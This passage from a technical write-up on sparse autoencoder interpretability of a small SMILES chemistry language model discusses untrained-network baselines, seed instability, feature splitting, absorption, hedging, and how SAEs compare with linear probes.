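H = −Σ p(token) log₂ p(token)

where p(token) is each token's share of the latent's total activation. As an illustrative case, a latent that fires only on opening brackets has an entropy of 0 bits. In paracetamol, a latent that fires equally at every token where ring 1 is open covers five lower-case carbons and four other tokens, which gives about 1.9 bits. In the trained Pythia models, entropy rose through the layers. In the randomized ones it tended to stay low because the latents fired on one or a few token types.

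Single-token latents are the most vulnerable to this problem. An SAE on an untrained SMolLM could plausibly find bracket and ring-digit latents much like those of Jindal and Ju, and an automated explanation of these latents would be correct for both the trained and untrained networks.

Scoring latents against a parser's labels helps because a latent that tracks depth or ring state must respond differently to the same token in different contexts. But even with exact labels, a good fit doesn't show that training the model produced the latent. For instance, a latent for opening brackets correlates with depth but can arise in an untrained model. As with probes, the researcher still has to run the same analysis on an untrained network.

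Trained and random networks may be easier to tell apart when the models are small. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between the two in the smaller Pythia models, and they cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose automated scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In the chess and Othello experiments described earlier, SAEs trained on models with random weights recovered almost nothing of the board. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from these games because many of its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words.

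SMILES has properties of both kinds. Ring digits are tied to particular tokens, like words, while ring state depends on the whole history, like a chess position. An untrained SMolLM should therefore come close to the trained one on ring digits but fall behind on ring state, a prediction the baseline would test.

### Different seeds give different latents

An SAE's latents also depend on the random seed used to initialize it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once for encoder directions and once for output directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

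Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the share fell to 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in just one. Some of these had good explanations, so a single training run can miss interpretable latents.

Suppose a model stores bracket depths 0 to 5 along a curve. One SAE might have latents for depths 0–1, 2–3 and 4–5, while another might have them for depths 0, 1–2, 3–4 and 5. Both describe the same curve, but few of their latents match.

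Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent from one SAE reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared in almost every run and 10% in almost none. The unstable latents fired less often and mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same subspace of the hidden state in every run.

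They also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Stability also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one, which automated interpretability scores did not do. It may be less useful on SMolLM because, with only 50 token types in 64 dimensions, SAEs on an untrained network might find the same token latents every time. A researcher should therefore also compare stability on trained and untrained models, and report the share of seeds in which each named latent reappears.

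### Splitting and absorption

Splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two latents in a Gemma-2-2B SAE, one for words that start with a capital L and one for words that start with a lower-case l.

In SMILES, for example, a latent for ring digits might split into one for digits that open a ring and another for digits that close one. Each would have perfect precision but cover only half the ring digits, giving an F1 of 0.67, though together they would cover all of them. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by training a probe on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and looking for a jump in F1. Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the parts.

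Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent does not fire wherever a more specific one does, and the specific latent takes over the general latent's part of the reconstruction. In this made-up example, a model uses the direction (1, 0) for "at least one bracket is open" and (0, 1) for "at least two are open". The last two rows give the activations of the general latent, then the specific latent.

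| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Without absorption | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| With absorption | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 |

In the last row, the specific latent's output direction changes to (1, 1)/√2, so both versions reconstruct every hidden state perfectly. But absorption lowers the L1 penalty at depth 2 from 2λ to 1.41λ, and in a TopK SAE it frees one of the k places. Training for sparsity therefore favors absorption whenever one property implies another.

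With the depth frequencies used earlier (50% of tokens at depth 0, 30% at depth 1 and 20% deeper), the general latent now misses 40% of the tokens where a bracket is open. Its correlation with depth falls from 0.85 to 0.18, although the SAE has lost no information.

Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. This effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, so the latent had been carrying the first-letter information. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

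Because SMILES has exact labels, a researcher can easily list the tokens where a bracket is open but the general latent does not fire. They can then check whether the same specific latents consistently fire on those tokens.

### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each property. If the dictionary has too few latents, one latent may merge correlated properties instead. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. It happens because a latent that partly represents two properties can leave less reconstruction error than one that represents a single property cleanly.

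The bracket example shows this if the SAE has only one latent. With the same depth frequencies and no offset, a clean latent along (1, 0) leaves an average squared error of 0.2. The best direction is (0.89, 0.45), which weights "at least two are open" half as much as "at least one is open" and cuts the error to 0.1. The merged latent also has a higher correlation with depth, 0.95 instead of 0.85, so a search for the best depth latent would select it. Anyone who then tried to use it to change only whether a bracket is open would also push the model towards a second open bracket.

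Properties can merge even when neither implies the other. In toy models, Chanin and colleagues found that a latent for one property picks up some of a positively correlated property and a negative amount of an anti-correlated one. A stronger L1 penalty sometimes prevented merging between positively correlated properties, but not between anti-correlated ones. A property without its own latent can also end up in the SAE's offset. For example, if ring 1 is open at half the tokens and no latent represents this, the offset may contain half of the "ring 1 is open" direction.

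To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had merged two properties and one of them then got its own latent, the old latent's output direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the shift along 64 random directions as a baseline and averaged the result over the old latents. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but it never disappeared completely at larger sizes.

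This measure needs adjusting for the smaller SMolLM. Any 64 independent directions cover all 64 dimensions of its hidden state, so the new latents and the random ones would capture the same shift and the score would always be zero. Adding only about eight latents would avoid the problem.

### The wrong sparsity setting

In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiment, SAEs with few active latents tended to have latents with high precision but low recall, while those with many tended to have latents with low precision but high recall. The cleanest latents came from SAEs with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best number varied by letter.

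At position 14 of paracetamol, the token is an oxygen inside a branch, and ring 1 is open. With only one active latent, the SAE would have to represent that whole combination with a single latent, which would be precise but would miss other open brackets. With 32 active latents in a 64-wide hidden state, a bracket latent might also fire weakly where no bracket is open, because this corrects small reconstruction errors.

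Allowing more active latents also made SAEs less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80, the share of unstable latents rose from 5% to 12%. SAEs with an L1 penalty were much more stable. With about 62 latents active, 0.3% of their latents were unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs at k = 64. The penalty that Jindal and Ju used may therefore have made their SAEs more stable.

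No single setting avoids all these problems. A researcher could train SAEs on SMolLM with k = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and check whether the same bracket and ring latents appear at neighboring values of k.

### Small dictionaries and little data

The table lists how each fault changes with a smaller dictionary or less training data.

| Fault | Smaller dictionary | Less training data |
|---|---|---|
| Different latents from different seeds | less | more |
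| Splitting | less | not measured in these studies |
| Absorption | less | no consistent effect |
| Hedging | more | not measured in these studies |

Small dictionaries are therefore prone to hedging, and enlarging them makes absorption and splitting more likely. Whether a dictionary is small depends on how many properties the model represents. SMolLM's 512 latents may be plenty for 50 tokens and a few counters, but too few if the model also represents many combinations of them.

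Training an SAE on little data mainly makes its latents less reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched latents in the large-sample SAE after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality after 5 million tokens.

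Ghosh and colleagues used 16,384 latents in their main BatchTopK experiments, so 25 million tokens is about 1,500 per latent, the same ratio as in SMolLM's SAEs. SMolLM's data is far simpler and its SAEs used an L1 penalty, so its latents may well be reproducible at a rate above 17%. Jindal and Ju report that the best correlations stayed steady as they increased the number of molecules, but this doesn't settle the question, because a different latent could achieve the same correlation each time.

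More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of latents were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens.

### SAE latents against linear probes

Linear probes usually detect known properties better than SAEs do, as these faults would suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Peng and colleagues describe the study as training one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's hidden states and another on SAE latents. The latents gave no advantage, even with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where a sparse set of meaningful latents might have helped most.

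Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, where logistic regression on the hidden states and three other methods beat the SAE. In the first-letter experiment, no SAE's best latents matched the linear probe on average either.

Peng and colleagues reply that these tests give the researcher the concept in advance, whereas the strength of SAEs is finding unknown ones, such as which features of a headline predict clicks. They also cite newer work in which SAEs do better on known concepts, especially after accounting for cost.

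The reply is convincing about what SAEs are for, but it makes the baselines more important. When a property is already known, exact labels can show that a latent fails to activate when it should or combines two properties. A newly discovered property has no labels to check against, and a frozen SAE or an untrained network could also produce a latent with a plausible description.

Researchers can avoid this problem with a SMILES model. Suppose a latent seems to fire on atoms where a ring is about to close. Once the researcher states that property precisely, a program can label it in new molecules. A linear probe can then test whether the property is readable from the hidden state, with the same baselines as for depth or ring state.
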